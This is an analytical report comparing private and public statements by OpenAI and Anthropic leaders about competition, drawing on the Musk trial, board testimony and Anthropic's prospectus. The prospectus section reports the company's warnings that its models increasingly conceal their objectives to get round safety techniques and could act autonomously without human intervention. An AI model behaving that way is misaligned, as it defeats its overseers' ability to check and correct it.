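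| Private evidence | Main subject | Nearest public statement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brockman, September 2017: what would take him to $1 billion? | Money | OpenAI Charter, April 2018 | Omission |
| Musk, September 2017: OpenAI must not lose its "moral high ground" as it becomes a company | Reputation | OpenAI Charter | Omission |
| Brockman, 6 November 2017: he and Sutskever "truly want the b-corp" | Legal structure | OpenAI Charter | Omission |
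| Brockman, 6 November 2017: OpenAI could quickly lose its "great position of power" | Race | OpenAI Charter | Change of emphasis |
| Former directors and executives, testifying in 2026: Altman withheld or misstated important facts | Trust | The board's statement on dismissing Altman, November 2023 | Match on the charge, omission of the examples |

### Brockman's diary, with and without the cuts

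Brockman, now OpenAI's president, kept a journal in the autumn of 2017, while he, Altman and Sutskever were negotiating with Musk over a for-profit company. Musk's lawyers obtained it in discovery and called it a diary. Gonzalez Rogers quoted from it in the January 2026 order that sent the case to trial. Fortune (2026) described the journal as the most damaging piece of evidence for Musk's claim that the founders had lied to him as a donor.

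In his best-known diary entry, from September 2017, Brockman called the moment "the only chance we have to get out from Elon" and asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Fortune reported that he expected Musk's terms to wreck both the founders' freedom to choose and "the economics". He wanted to escape Musk's control and become very rich, and neither motive concerns the race to build advanced AI. The "Honest Thoughts" email, which he and Sutskever sent Musk that same month, contains milder versions of both. The diary is much blunter, but Brockman had already told Musk that money played a part.

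Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, questioned Brockman about the entry on 4 May. Brockman testified that his stake in OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026). Molo asked why he had not donated most of it to the company's nonprofit foundation. The stake's value in 2026 is weak evidence of what Brockman wanted in 2017, when nobody held shares in OpenAI. Brockman's question about $1 billion is better evidence, because he wrote it at the time and for himself.

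Atkins (2026), in *'What Will Take Me To $1B?'*, reported that Brockman wrote the line only days after telling Musk that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit. But Brockman told jurors that he had never committed to Musk to keep OpenAI a nonprofit, according to Yuan (2026), in *Personal diary of OpenAI's Brockman revealed to US jury in Musk lawsuit*.

The entries from 6 November 2017 reveal more about candour. Musk's lawyers quoted Brockman as writing that he and Sutskever could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". The founders used "B-corp" to mean a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The lawyers also quoted him as predicting that Musk's story would "correctly be that we weren't honest with him", and as writing that converting without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt". One of the lawyers, Marc Toberoff,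 said the January order confirmed "substantial evidence" of "knowingly false assurances", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*.

OpenAI answered on 16 January with *The truth Elon left out* (2026), a post that printed longer extracts and accused Musk of cherry-picking. The longer extracts change the meaning of some quotations. After writing that a promise might turn out to be a lie, Brockman tried to avoid making a false one by working out what he could honestly tell Musk instead: "right now we have these concerns, we want to see the fundraising landscape". The words "morally bankrupt" also come from a passage about something he thought it would be wrong to do. OpenAI argued that Brockman and Sutskever therefore never accepted Musk's demand for a commitment, and that "No one ever lied to Elon".

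The longer text doesn't fully clear Brockman. The statement he drafted for Musk was probably true, but it left out what he and Sutskever had concluded over breakfast, that "we truly want the b-corp". If he used it, he deliberately withheld that conclusion from Musk as an alternative to lying.

OpenAI replied that the preference for a B-corp "was not a secret" and that the two men had shared their thinking with Musk and his staff. This is hard to accept in full, because Brockman expected Musk to complain, correctly, that they had not been honest about still wanting the for-profit "just without him". Musk's lawyers cut those last three words from their quotation, although they probably help Musk's case. Musk knew that his co-founders liked the idea of a for-profit company, but he may not have known that they were considering one that excluded him, or that Brockman had written, "the true answer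 is that we want him out".

OpenAI and Musk each shortened the diary in ways that helped them. Fortune reported that Brockman and Altman assured Musk at a meeting on 6 November that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit. The notes OpenAI printed don't include that assurance. In Brockman's account of a meeting, Musk doubted that anyone could raise $10 billion for a nonprofit but was "super supportive" of them trying. But OpenAI marked a gap in that extract, and its post left out the September line about $1 billion.

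### Musk as the next competitor

In their emails, OpenAI's founders almost always feared Google or DeepMind as the rival. By November 2017, Brockman was also worried about Musk, who was still on OpenAI's board. According to OpenAI, Musk had begun pressing for a merger with Tesla and seemed likely to build AGI there whatever the others decided. Brockman wrote that he was "really unsure" things would "end in a good place" if Musk started a competitor. He added that OpenAI had "this great position of power" but it could "all go away very quickly".

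Brockman may have meant a good place for the world, for OpenAI or for both. Five months later, in the Charter, OpenAI warned the public about a competitive race without time for safety precautions and said it had to be at the cutting edge. Brockman's entry contains similar ideas, but he gave much more weight to OpenAI's own position. Readers of the Charter also had no way to know that one of the competitors OpenAI had in mind was its most famous donor.

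Brockman's diary shows that a lack of cash was not yet slowing OpenAI down when its leaders were seeking a for-profit structure. OpenAI says it needed a for-profit company because it had to find billions of dollars to pursue its mission, and that it told Musk in November 2017 it would eventually need $10 billion. Brockman wrote on 6 November that it needed $150 million at most for 2018, and that "right now more dollars wouldn't make us move faster". He expected the situation to be totally different after two research projects, one involving a robot hand. The two figures are compatible, because the $10 billion was for later years. OpenAI's leaders wanted a new structure because of what they thought the race would cost in future.

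They also considered how the change would look. According to notes from a call that September, Musk said OpenAI had to work out how to turn from a nonprofit into a B-corp or ordinary company that was still "essentially philanthropic". He said it was "absolutely vital" that OpenAI "must tell the story and not lose moral high ground". Brockman agreed, and his January 2018 description of the moral high ground as OpenAI's biggest tool echoed what Musk had told him four months earlier.

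On the same call, Sutskever suggested that the new company's mission could be to minimise "ex risk", meaning existential risk, "by building friendly AGI". This is some evidence that he cared about safety even in private, but it's weaker evidence than if Musk's side had produced it, because OpenAI selected the extract for its own defence.

The diary also adds to what the emails revealed about the $1 billion pledge. At the November meeting, two years after the launch, Musk complained that he had not expected to provide 70 percent of the cash. Brockman recorded him as saying that "there are all these names on the website and they haven't contributed." Other donors eventually paid about twice as much as he did. The launch post attributed the $1 billion to nine donors together, although Mint described it as Musk's own public pledge. The diary doesn't show what each donor had promised either.

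### Race reasoning on the witness stand

Musk told the jury that OpenAI was founded as a counterweight to Google, which then employed most of the best researchers. OpenAI's launch post had not mentioned this rival. "The reason that OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a speciesist," Musk testified, according to Mint. He said that Page, a Google co-founder, used the word after Musk expressed a preference for AI that did not wipe out all humans. His testimony matches the founding emails on the main point, although in the emails he had blamed Hassabis more than Page. Musk had told the Page story many times before the trial.

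Musk also told lawyers why he founded xAI, according to Jacobs, in *Musk vs. OpenAI trial begins with internal emails, AGI governance*. He said he had held back from launching an AI company until 2023 because he feared AI might do more harm than good, but later came to see this as "naïve" because others would build AGI whether he took part or not. Altman had made nearly the same argument for racing in his email of May 2015 but kept it out of OpenAI's launch post, whereas Musk made it in a lawsuit he had started himself.

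The rest of Musk's explanation, that fear of AI held him back until 2023, is hard to reconcile with the notes from 2017. That September he wanted to lead a for-profit OpenAI, said he was "pretty excited about doing this" and asked his co-founders to make it happen "as quickly as possible". According to OpenAI, he then planned to pursue AGI at Tesla. Jacobs paraphrased most of what Musk told the lawyers, so Musk may have included qualifications that the paraphrase omits.

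In February 2023, Altman texted Musk, calling him "my hero" and saying that it hurt when he attacked OpenAI in public. In a reply quoted by Fortune, Musk apologised for causing hurt, "but the fate of civilization is at stake". The following month he founded xAI, a competitor to OpenAI. Musk may have been sincere, because someone who fears AI can still decide to build it. But if he was already planning a rival company, he left an important fact out of the conversation.

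Altman took the stand on 12 May, in the third week of the trial, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). He testified that Musk had wanted both to profit from OpenAI and to control it, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). He said he was most alarmed when the co-founders asked Musk what would happen to that control after his death and Musk answered, "maybe I should pass it to my children", according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

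Brockman and Sutskever's September 2017 emails warned Musk about "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", which supports Altman's general point. There is less evidence for the remark about children, which OpenAI had mentioned in January in its own commentary but not in the quoted notes. Both sides claimed to want AGI that no single person controlled, as ABC News reported, and each accused the other of having tried to take it over.

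OpenAI's lawyers also used competition to defend its structure. In Jacobs's summary, they argued that a capped-profit company was the only realistic way to pay for the infrastructure needed to compete with rivals such as Anthropic and Google. The lawyers were franker about rivals than OpenAI had been in 2019, when it explained the same structure by its need for capital and its mission. But their argument may describe OpenAI's needs in 2026 better than its motives in 2019, when Google was already a competitor but Anthropic did not yet exist.

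Some of the other messages that attracted attention have little to do with racing and are stronger evidence of Microsoft's influence over who would oversee OpenAI. While Altman was negotiating his return in November 2023, he, Nadella and other Microsoft executives texted about who should join OpenAI's new board. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, rejected Diane Greene, who had once run Google's cloud business, with the words "strong, strong no". Scott may have objected because of her work at Google, but Mint's account of the texts doesn't include his reason.

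### What the board knew

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman, saying publicly that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". It gave no examples in that sentence, so outsiders could only guess whether the board was worried about safety, money, speed or something personal. Altman returned within days after staff objected.

On 6 May 2026, the jury saw video testimony from Helen Toner, one of the directors who removed Altman. She said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 from social media, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). She described this as part of a wider pattern of secrecy, dishonesty and resistance to oversight, and said she had grown "used to the board not being ... informed about things". Tasha McCauley, another former director,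 also testified about concerns over Altman's truthfulness, the Los Angeles Times reported.

Shivon Zilis, who was on the board when ChatGPT came out, gave a similar account. She said directors "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*. Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, which is a reason to treat her testimony cautiously. But Toner has no such connection to Musk, and since their accounts agree, the board probably was not informed.

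In a video deposition, Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, said Altman had told her that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board that reviewed models before release. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "no" (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*).

The model was probably GPT-4 Turbo. Molo put a similar scenario about it to David Schizer, Musk's expert on nonprofits, who answered assuming that Molo would prove the facts. According to Piedmont Exedra, Schizer said a board could not accept such conduct from a chief executive. His answer was about a board's duties and adds no evidence that the episode happened as Molo described.

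These accounts are consistent with the board's public charge in 2023 and add details it left out. But they are recollections from 2026, so they are less reliable evidence of what each director was thinking when voting than a message from 2023 would be. They are also mostly about trust in Altman, and none of the quoted testimony explains why he didn't tell the board about ChatGPT or why he wanted a model to skip review. He may have been trying to beat a competitor, but a chief executive who disliked supervision could have done the same things without any competitors.

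Whatever the reason for the missing notice, the board first saw ChatGPT's launch on social media, so it had no chance to consider whether OpenAI should risk starting a race. ChatGPT's success set off much of the competition that followed. OpenAI had warned against this kind of race in its Charter, and the nonprofit board was supposed to hold the company to its mission.

OpenAI wanted to answer the charges against Altman by telling the jury about the law firm WilmerHale's investigation of his dismissal. Before the trial, Judge Gonzalez Rogers of the US District Court for the Northern District of California barred the defence from saying that a prominent firm had conducted an independent investigation, because she didn't want a second trial about the investigation itself. Witnesses could say only that OpenAI had consulted lawyers. Jurors therefore heard the former directors' criticism without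 the company's main reply. OpenAI dismissed Musk's wider allegations as sour grapes.

### A trial that kept AI's dangers at the edge

Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence." She aimed the warning particularly at Musk's side. When Musk's lawyer, Molo, argued that "we all could die" because of AI, she pointed out that Musk was "creating a company that is in the exact space" despite those risks, according to TechRadar.

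Judge Gonzalez Rogers's main ruling on the subject concerned Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and Musk's only expert on AI technology. Russell offered four opinions. She let him testify that AI was powerful and transformative, that it carried substantial risks without more work on controlling it, and that companies and governments had "very strong incentives" to pursue AGI despite the risks. OpenAI had objected that the opinion about incentives rested on Russell's "say-so" and an anonymous news article. She answered that Russell had studied AI for nearly fifty years and had pointed to massive private investment.

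She excluded Russell's fourth opinion, that AI's risks could become catastrophic if nobody dealt with them adequately. Russell had cited other people's estimates of the probability of human extinction, and Musk's lawyers conceded that he did not adopt them as his own. She wrote that an expert may not simply pass on such hearsay and that the danger of prejudice was too great. NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* reported that Molo tried again during the trial and failed.

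The rest of Russell's testimony had more to do with why companies race than most of the evidence about Brockman's money or Altman's honesty did. PC Gamer quoted him describing concerns at Google DeepMind "that they were in a race that they couldn't pull out of". He was recounting what he had heard about Google, so this is weak evidence about OpenAI's own decisions. eWeek's *Stuart Russell's 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk's OpenAI Case* said he gave jurors a serious way to think about competition over AGI but did not show that OpenAI had broken a specific founding promise. Russell offered no opinion on OpenAI's particular safety practices.

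The judge's limits made sense for a dispute about a charity. Without them, both sides might have spent weeks on forecasts that no jury could test. But she also excluded some relevant material, including a former OpenAI executive's May 2024 posts about why he had left, because the posts were hearsay and had no bearing on when Musk should have discovered his claims. The jury then decided the case on that timing question.

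As a result, the trial never tested whether competition had led OpenAI to shorten its safety work or release products sooner. An inquiry could have started with Murati's testimony about a model that Altman wanted to send past the safety board. Records of OpenAI's discussions about the model's release date could show whether a rival's plans influenced it.

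## What did Anthropic tell investors and staff about staying ahead?

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start a company that they said would put safety first, so they have had to justify themselves more than most when arguing for moving fast. Outsiders have little evidence to check their explanations against. No lawsuit has exposed the emails of Anthropic's leaders on anything like the scale of Musk's case against OpenAI. The private record on competition consists mainly of one fundraising document, one message from chief executive Dario Amodei to his staff, one draft announcement and an investor's memory of a conversation. Anthropic also wrote a prospectus for investors, which has been public since October 2026.

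| Private evidence | Nearest public statement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fundraising deck, early 2023: the makers of the best 2025/26 models will be too far ahead to catch | *Core Views on AI Safety*, 8 March 2023 | Omission of the lasting lead, change of emphasis on timing |
| An investor's recollection: Amodei spoke of a commitment not to push the frontier forward with a launch | *Core Views* | No document to compare |
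| Amodei to staff, July 2025: Anthropic will seek money from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar | Amodei's essay on democracies and AI, October 2024 | Omission at most, because the dates are nine months apart |
| Draft announcement of the Mythos model, leaked in March 2026 | Anthropic's announcement of the model, April 2026 | Match |

### A lead that nobody could close

In the spring of 2023 Anthropic was raising its third major funding round. TechCrunch obtained the pitch deck and reported that the company wanted as much as $5 billion over two years to compete with OpenAI and enter more than a dozen industries. The plan centred on a "frontier model" with the working name Claude-Next. According to the extract in Slashdot's *Inside Google-Backed Anthropic's $5 Billion, 4-Year Plan To Take on OpenAI*, Anthropic told investors that this model would be 10 times more capable than the most powerful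 AI of the day and would cost a billion dollars to build over the next 18 months. AIwire (2023) added that Anthropic was seeking $300 million at a valuation of $4.1 billion, and had raised only half of the $300 million when it wrote the deck.

Anthropic estimated that training the model would take about 10^25 floating point operations, the arithmetic steps researchers count to measure computing. TechCrunch described that as several orders of magnitude beyond the biggest existing models. That was probably wrong about GPT-4, which OpenAI had released three weeks before TechCrunch's report. The research group Epoch AI later estimated that GPT-4 had taken roughly twice as many operations to train as Anthropic was planning, so the two companies' models would have used roughly similar amounts of computing. The figure of 10 times suggests either that Anthropic expected large gains from better methods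 or that it wrote the deck before GPT-4 appeared and was comparing itself with older models.

In the deck's most quoted passage, Anthropic told investors that such models "could begin to automate large portions of the economy". It believed the companies that trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". A cycle here is the interval between one generation of models and the next.

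The published extracts don't give a reason why the lead would last. Revenue from automating other people's work might pay for larger models than anyone else could afford, or the best models might help to build their own successors. In either case, a short contest would have a permanent result, and a company that waited until 2027 would be too late. This is a commercial reason to race, and the quoted lines contain no suggestion that the companies left behind would have been more careless with the technology.

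Anthropic published *Core views on AI safety* (2023), its main public account of itself, about four weeks before the deck came out. The company wrote that AI's impact might be comparable to that of the industrial and scientific revolutions, and that it was not confident the change would go well. It thought impact on this scale could start to arrive "perhaps in the coming decade". It also said it generally did not publish its research on making models more capable, because it did not want to speed up progress in capabilities.

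Anthropic gave investors a more urgent timeline than it gave the public. It told investors that models two or three years away could start to automate much of the economy, while its public account spoke of the coming decade. Both statements can be true, since 2025 falls within the decade after 2023.

Anthropic's plan for a model 10 times as capable as any other only partly conflicts with its wish not to speed up progress. It gave that wish as a reason for not publishing research and never promised to stop building larger models. A company can keep its methods to itself and still train the largest system it can afford. The model could also have been ordinary by the time it appeared, if OpenAI and Google had advanced just as far in the same 18 months.

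But keeping methods secret also protects a lead. In 2018 Karpathy warned Musk that OpenAI might be helping Google "for free" by publishing its research. A company hoping to get too far ahead to catch would have the same reason not to publish. Anthropic gave the public only the safety reason for secrecy. The deck shows that it also had a strong commercial interest in secrecy, but not that this interest determined its policy.

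The public essay leaves out the claim about a lasting lead. The omission matters more because Anthropic said it seemed timely "to explain our strategy and goals", and a belief that the contest might be settled for good within three years would affect almost any strategy. In *Anthropic*, a page of critical notes on the essay, Matuschak objected that the essay had no real discussion of anyone's incentives, although founders, funders and employees would all face enormous pressure to accelerate. He also found nothing on how Anthropic's actions would affect other laboratories. The deck partly supports his criticism, since it shows Anthropic using that pressure as a selling point but leaving it out of its public case.

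Anthropic was trying to raise money when it wrote the deck, and its leaders may have been less sure of the forecast than they sounded. If so, the essay's omission is less serious, but investors were given an exaggerated forecast.

### How much of a lead safety research needs

Anthropic's defenders answer the charge of inconsistency by saying that safety research requires frontier models. Anthropic made this argument publicly in *Core Views*. *Core Views* said that the most serious safety problems might appear only in systems close to human ability. It also said that some promising techniques, such as having a model criticise its own answers against a written set of principles, work only on large models. Researchers who study only small, outdated systems may therefore learn little about the dangerous ones. Anthropic acknowledged a difficult trade-off, because building large models for safety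 research may hasten the technology it is worried about.

Anthropic said in both the deck and the essay that it meant to train very large models, and it gave the public a reason that a sceptic could examine.

However, this argument only supports staying near the frontier, and Anthropic promised more than that in the deck. If three companies had equally capable models in 2026 and stayed level afterwards, safety researchers at all three could study the newest systems, which is what they need according to the argument. The argument doesn't require that other companies be unable to catch up. A lasting lead would need a separate justification, for instance that a company far in front can slow down when it finds a problem without being overtaken. Anthropic published something close to this reasoning, but only in 2026.

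Some readers have tried to reconcile the deck with a policy of restraint by pointing out that Anthropic wrote of "companies" in the plural. On this reading, it might have expected to keep pace with OpenAI, or stay slightly behind it, while both moved out of reach of newcomers such as the French start-up Mistral. Other readers answered that this would be a strange thing to mean when asking investors for a billion dollars, and that "anyone" naturally includes OpenAI. The plural does allow for several winners, but even on the first reading Anthropic would be in a small group that nobody else could join, and the public essay did not mention this prospect either.

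The strong form of the prediction had not come true by the autumn of 2026. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, the AI blogger Mowshowitz (2026) judged that Anthropic had struggled in the third quarter compared with OpenAI and others. It is too early to judge the weaker form, because the deck's "subsequent cycles" have just begun.

### The promise that nobody published

A second dispute concerns what Amodei told people in conversation. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, has recalled Amodei telling him about a commitment not to meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch. The recollection drew attention after Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024 and reported that its largest version scored higher than GPT-4 on a range of tests. People who worked on AI safety then argued online about whether Anthropic had ever made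 such a commitment and, if so, whether it had broken it.

Moskovitz's account deserves some weight, because as an early investor he had good access to Amodei, and he had no obvious reason to invent a promise. But it is his memory of a spoken remark, and "meaningfully" advancing the frontier is undefined. Narrowly beating a year-old model arguably wouldn't count. The promise also applies only to launching a model, so Anthropic could still train a more powerful model than anyone else's if it didn't release it.

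Anthropic's published policies contain no such commitment. The closest public text is again *Core Views*, where the company said that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began to offer Claude to outsiders once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. This is consistent with such a policy, but it shows only how Anthropic behaved in 2022, not that it had promised anyone to keep doing so.

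If Amodei did give this assurance, and meant it to last, it is hard to reconcile with the deck. One investor would have heard that Anthropic would avoid advancing the frontier with its releases, while others read that it planned a model far beyond the best then available and that the leaders of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead to catch. Both could be true only if Anthropic expected always to release second, or to sell something less than its best model. An email or note from one of the early conversations would be much better evidence than memory, but none has surfaced.

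### Money from the Gulf

The best evidence of how Amodei weighed competition against another principle is a Slack message to staff that *Wired* obtained in July 2025. In it, he said Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, and accepted that this would "enrich dictators". The Decoder's *Anthropic's CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* quotes him as writing that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on". He called this "a real downside" and said he was "not thrilled about it".

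According to *Wired*, Amodei justified seeking Gulf money by telling staff that the region could supply $100 billion or more, and that staying at the frontier would be substantially harder without that money. He also argued that Anthropic had wanted to discourage all AI companies from competing for Gulf support, but that this had failed and Anthropic, as a single company, was stuck with the situation.

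Amodei had taken a strong public position on authoritarian states in an October 2024 essay. He wrote that democracies "need to be able to set the terms" on which powerful AI enters the world, partly so that authoritarian governments could not overpower them. The Decoder cited this sentence alongside the message to staff as evidence of a compromise, and Amodei's own words support that description.

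In the message, Amodei distinguished between accepting a purely financial investment and placing the computing that trains AI in the Gulf, which he still considered dangerous. A shareholder without control does not set the terms for AI, so he could accept the first and oppose the second without contradicting himself. The distinction is open to doubt, because an investor who can refuse to provide the next $10 billion has influence even without a vote, but Amodei raised that risk himself.

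The dates also don't support a firm finding that he misled the public. The essay is nine months older than the message, and the cost of training rose steeply in between, so he may have changed his mind. In July 2025, the public did not know he thought that staying at the frontier might depend on this money. Anthropic listed Qatar's sovereign wealth fund among its investors when it announced a large funding round that September, but readers knew his reason for taking the money only because someone had leaked the message.

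Amodei addressed a slightly different matter in an interview within about two weeks of the leak. Critics such as Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, had accused him of believing that only he could build AI safely and of wanting to control the industry as a result. Fortune (2025) reported that Amodei called this an "outrageous lie" and insisted he had never said anything of the kind. He gave a humanitarian reason for urgency, speaking about his father, who died in 2006 of an illness that doctors learned to cure in most cases within a few years. His message to staff is consistent with his denial, since he argued there that Anthropic had to remain among the leaders, which is a smaller claim than that nobody else could be trusted to lead. But the message also shows that he felt a competitive reason for urgency, which he didn't give the interviewer.

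### Dropping the pause pledge in the open

In September 2023 Anthropic adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied the precautions it had to take to its models' capabilities. The company pledged to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, withdrew the pledge. *Semafor* reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer hold back unilaterally if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

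Anthropic announced this reversal publicly and published the competitive reasoning behind it. No known document shows that its leaders had privately given up on the pledge earlier. Critics can still call it a broken promise, because some people joined or defended Anthropic on the strength of the pledge, and Anthropic abandoned it under the competitive pressure it was meant to resist.

Under the condition about a lead, a company that is level with its rivals or behind them has no duty to stop. If every developer adopted the same rule, nobody would have a duty to stop in a close race, which is when safety work is most likely to suffer. Anthropic argues that pausing alone in those conditions would hand the lead to less careful developers and make nobody safer. That is a serious argument, and it is similar to Amodei's message about Gulf money. In both cases, the company would prefer everyone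 to hold back but won't do so alone.

Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy group Encode, listed the revised policy among Anthropic's actions that he thought were hard to reconcile with its reputation. Mowshowitz reproduced the list in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* in October 2026. Besides the withdrawn pledge, it includes deals for $500 billion of computing, heavy spending on AI that speeds up AI research, and a comment from Anthropic's side that "you can't do safety from second place". The comment followed the accord on advanced AI that several companies signed at the White House in September. The comment is much blunter than anything in *Core Views*, where Anthropic argued for working near the frontier. Taken literally, it would rule out the restraint that Moskovitz remembered Amodei describing.

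In a long reply to Calvin, Amodei treated the computing deals and the spending on automated research as ordinary, and listed sacrifices Anthropic had made. These were its support for California's AI safety law SB 53, its strict filters against biological misuse, its decision to delay Mythos, its refusal to sell to companies based in China, and its quarrel with the Department of War over military uses. Mowshowitz agreed that these were substantial sacrifices, though he thought circumstances had forced Anthropic into several of them. Amodei observed that a determined critic could find an ulterior motive behind each one. His list is compatible with Calvin's, which is mostly about Anthropic's place in the race, because a company can give up revenue in several areas and still decline to give up its place.

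In March 2026 *Fortune* found a draft announcement of Mythos, the model on Amodei's list, that Anthropic had left in a poorly secured online data store. In the draft, Anthropic called Mythos the most capable model it had ever built and warned that its ability to find weaknesses in software could help attackers. The company made both points when it announced the model the next month, and it limited access to selected organisations. The match between the draft and the announcement is weak evidence of candour, because Anthropic's staff had written the draft for publication.

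### What Anthropic told the buyers of its shares

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus for selling shares to the public to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. It published the prospectus on 26 October and amended it on 2 November, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1*. Anthropic faces stricter legal liability for false statements in the prospectus than in the 2023 deck.

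The filing opens with a statement of "Company Purpose", which is to develop advanced AI for the benefit of humanity. The Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) counted 42 uses of the term and quoted Anthropic's warning that "We cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose". Anthropic declined the columnist's request for comment because of rules that restrict what a company may say while it is offering shares.

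Anthropic's warnings about danger are unusually stark for a company selling shares. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company says that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that people inside the company share this concern. Anthropic also says that increasingly autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". It warns that its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure whether they are behaving as intended "may decline as a result".

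Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and "in the passive voice", treated controlling its models as a mostly routine problem, and was "downplaying the danger quite a lot". Some of the filing's sentences fit this description. The Los Angeles Times quotes a passage in which advanced systems could pose existential risks "if not developed and deployed responsibly", which leaves open who might be irresponsible. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* quotes a similar passage about systems that people misuse, weaponise or give too much autonomy, together with Anthropic's claim to take a "different approach from that of a typical company". A reader could conclude that the danger comes mainly from others.

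Other passages in the filing describe a danger inside the company. Anthropic told investors that its own models write "a large and growing share of our code" and increasingly carry out its research, including safety research. According to Nolan, the company warned that if those models misbehaved, they could weaken this work or affect the training of later models. Mowshowitz is therefore right about the tone of the passages on extinction but too sweeping about the filing as a whole.

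He has a better case on the size of the risk. Amodei has estimated the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 percent. An investor who read only that AI "could pose" such a risk would not know that the chief executive thought it so likely. The two public accounts differ in emphasis, and Amodei was speaking for himself when he gave the blunter one.

### Building the next model with the last one

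Anthropic's account of competition in the prospectus centers on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do so much of the work of building their successors that progress speeds up sharply. Mowshowitz uses the industry slang for this, "closing the loop". In his summary, this is Anthropic's core business plan, and the company claims that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to achieve it. The wording is his, and he is a critic, so the filing itself may be more qualified. If the summary is fair, though, Anthropic has now said publicly something very close to what it told a few investors in 2023, when its deck predicted that whoever trained the best models would be impossible to catch. The prospectus adds recursive self-improvement as a way that could happen.

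Anthropic also told investors how the plan might go wrong. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports the company's warnings that flaws in one model could pass into the next in ways "difficult to detect or remediate", and that new models might arrive too quickly for it to test and protect them. *Anthropic's IPO statement* (Carpenter, 2026), a sarcastic commentary, quotes the company's admission that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its own development "until after it has occurred".

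In a more detailed amended version, Anthropic disclosed that it might soon reach its internal threshold for "sharply accelerated AI-driven progress", according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relayed a TechCrunch report. The company said it had not found any current model to be over the threshold, but was still evaluating the data. It acknowledged that it had not always spotted past accelerations immediately. It also said it did not expect to be able to let Claude design and build new frontier models safely without people who oversee and understand the process, and was considering changing its Responsible Scaling Policy to keep humans in control.

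These statements are compatible only while Anthropic can keep up with its rivals by handing more of its research to Claude and having people supervise the results. A rival might remove its human supervisors and move faster. Anthropic would then expect to lose, according to Mowshowitz's summary of its business plan, but its own safety assessment implies that removing its own supervisors would be unacceptably dangerous. The February 2026 policy gives little assurance that Anthropic would put safety first, because it no longer requires the company to stop when it lacks a significant lead.

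David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that investors' money would pay for "a race to more autonomous AI", even though Anthropic admitted that its models' abilities might grow faster than its means of keeping them safe. He called this a governance problem that could affect society. His observation is accurate, but it is also a point in favour of the prospectus as a disclosure. In 2023 Anthropic told the public about its safety worries and gave investors its forecast of a decisive lead, whereas by late 2026 anyone could download a document containing both.

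### Slowing down, if everyone does

Six weeks before the prospectus appeared, Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities" of AI models, that progress would still seem fast, and that people had to use the extra time wisely. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reported this passage alongside the terms of the share offering, in which Anthropic and its existing shareholders hoped to raise up to $64.4 billion. Business partners, including Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, were to put in another $26 billion.

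Anthropic sought so much money weeks after its chief executive called for a slowdown that it could be accused of hypocrisy. Whether that accusation is fair depends partly on whom Amodei meant by "we". His proposals show that he meant the industry. If he had meant Anthropic alone, the share offering would be hard to explain. He asked for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for developers to coordinate the pace of progress, and for governments to cooperate internationally. He committed Anthropic to the first proposal whatever its competitors did, while the other two would require agreement with others.

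The prospectus matches the essay. Mowshowitz reported that Anthropic would accept the evaluators but would not slow down alone, because it believed the other measures would work only if they applied across the industry. Mowshowitz clearly wanted more, and people who saw only the headline about slowing down may have expected more. But Amodei had stated the condition publicly before investors read it.

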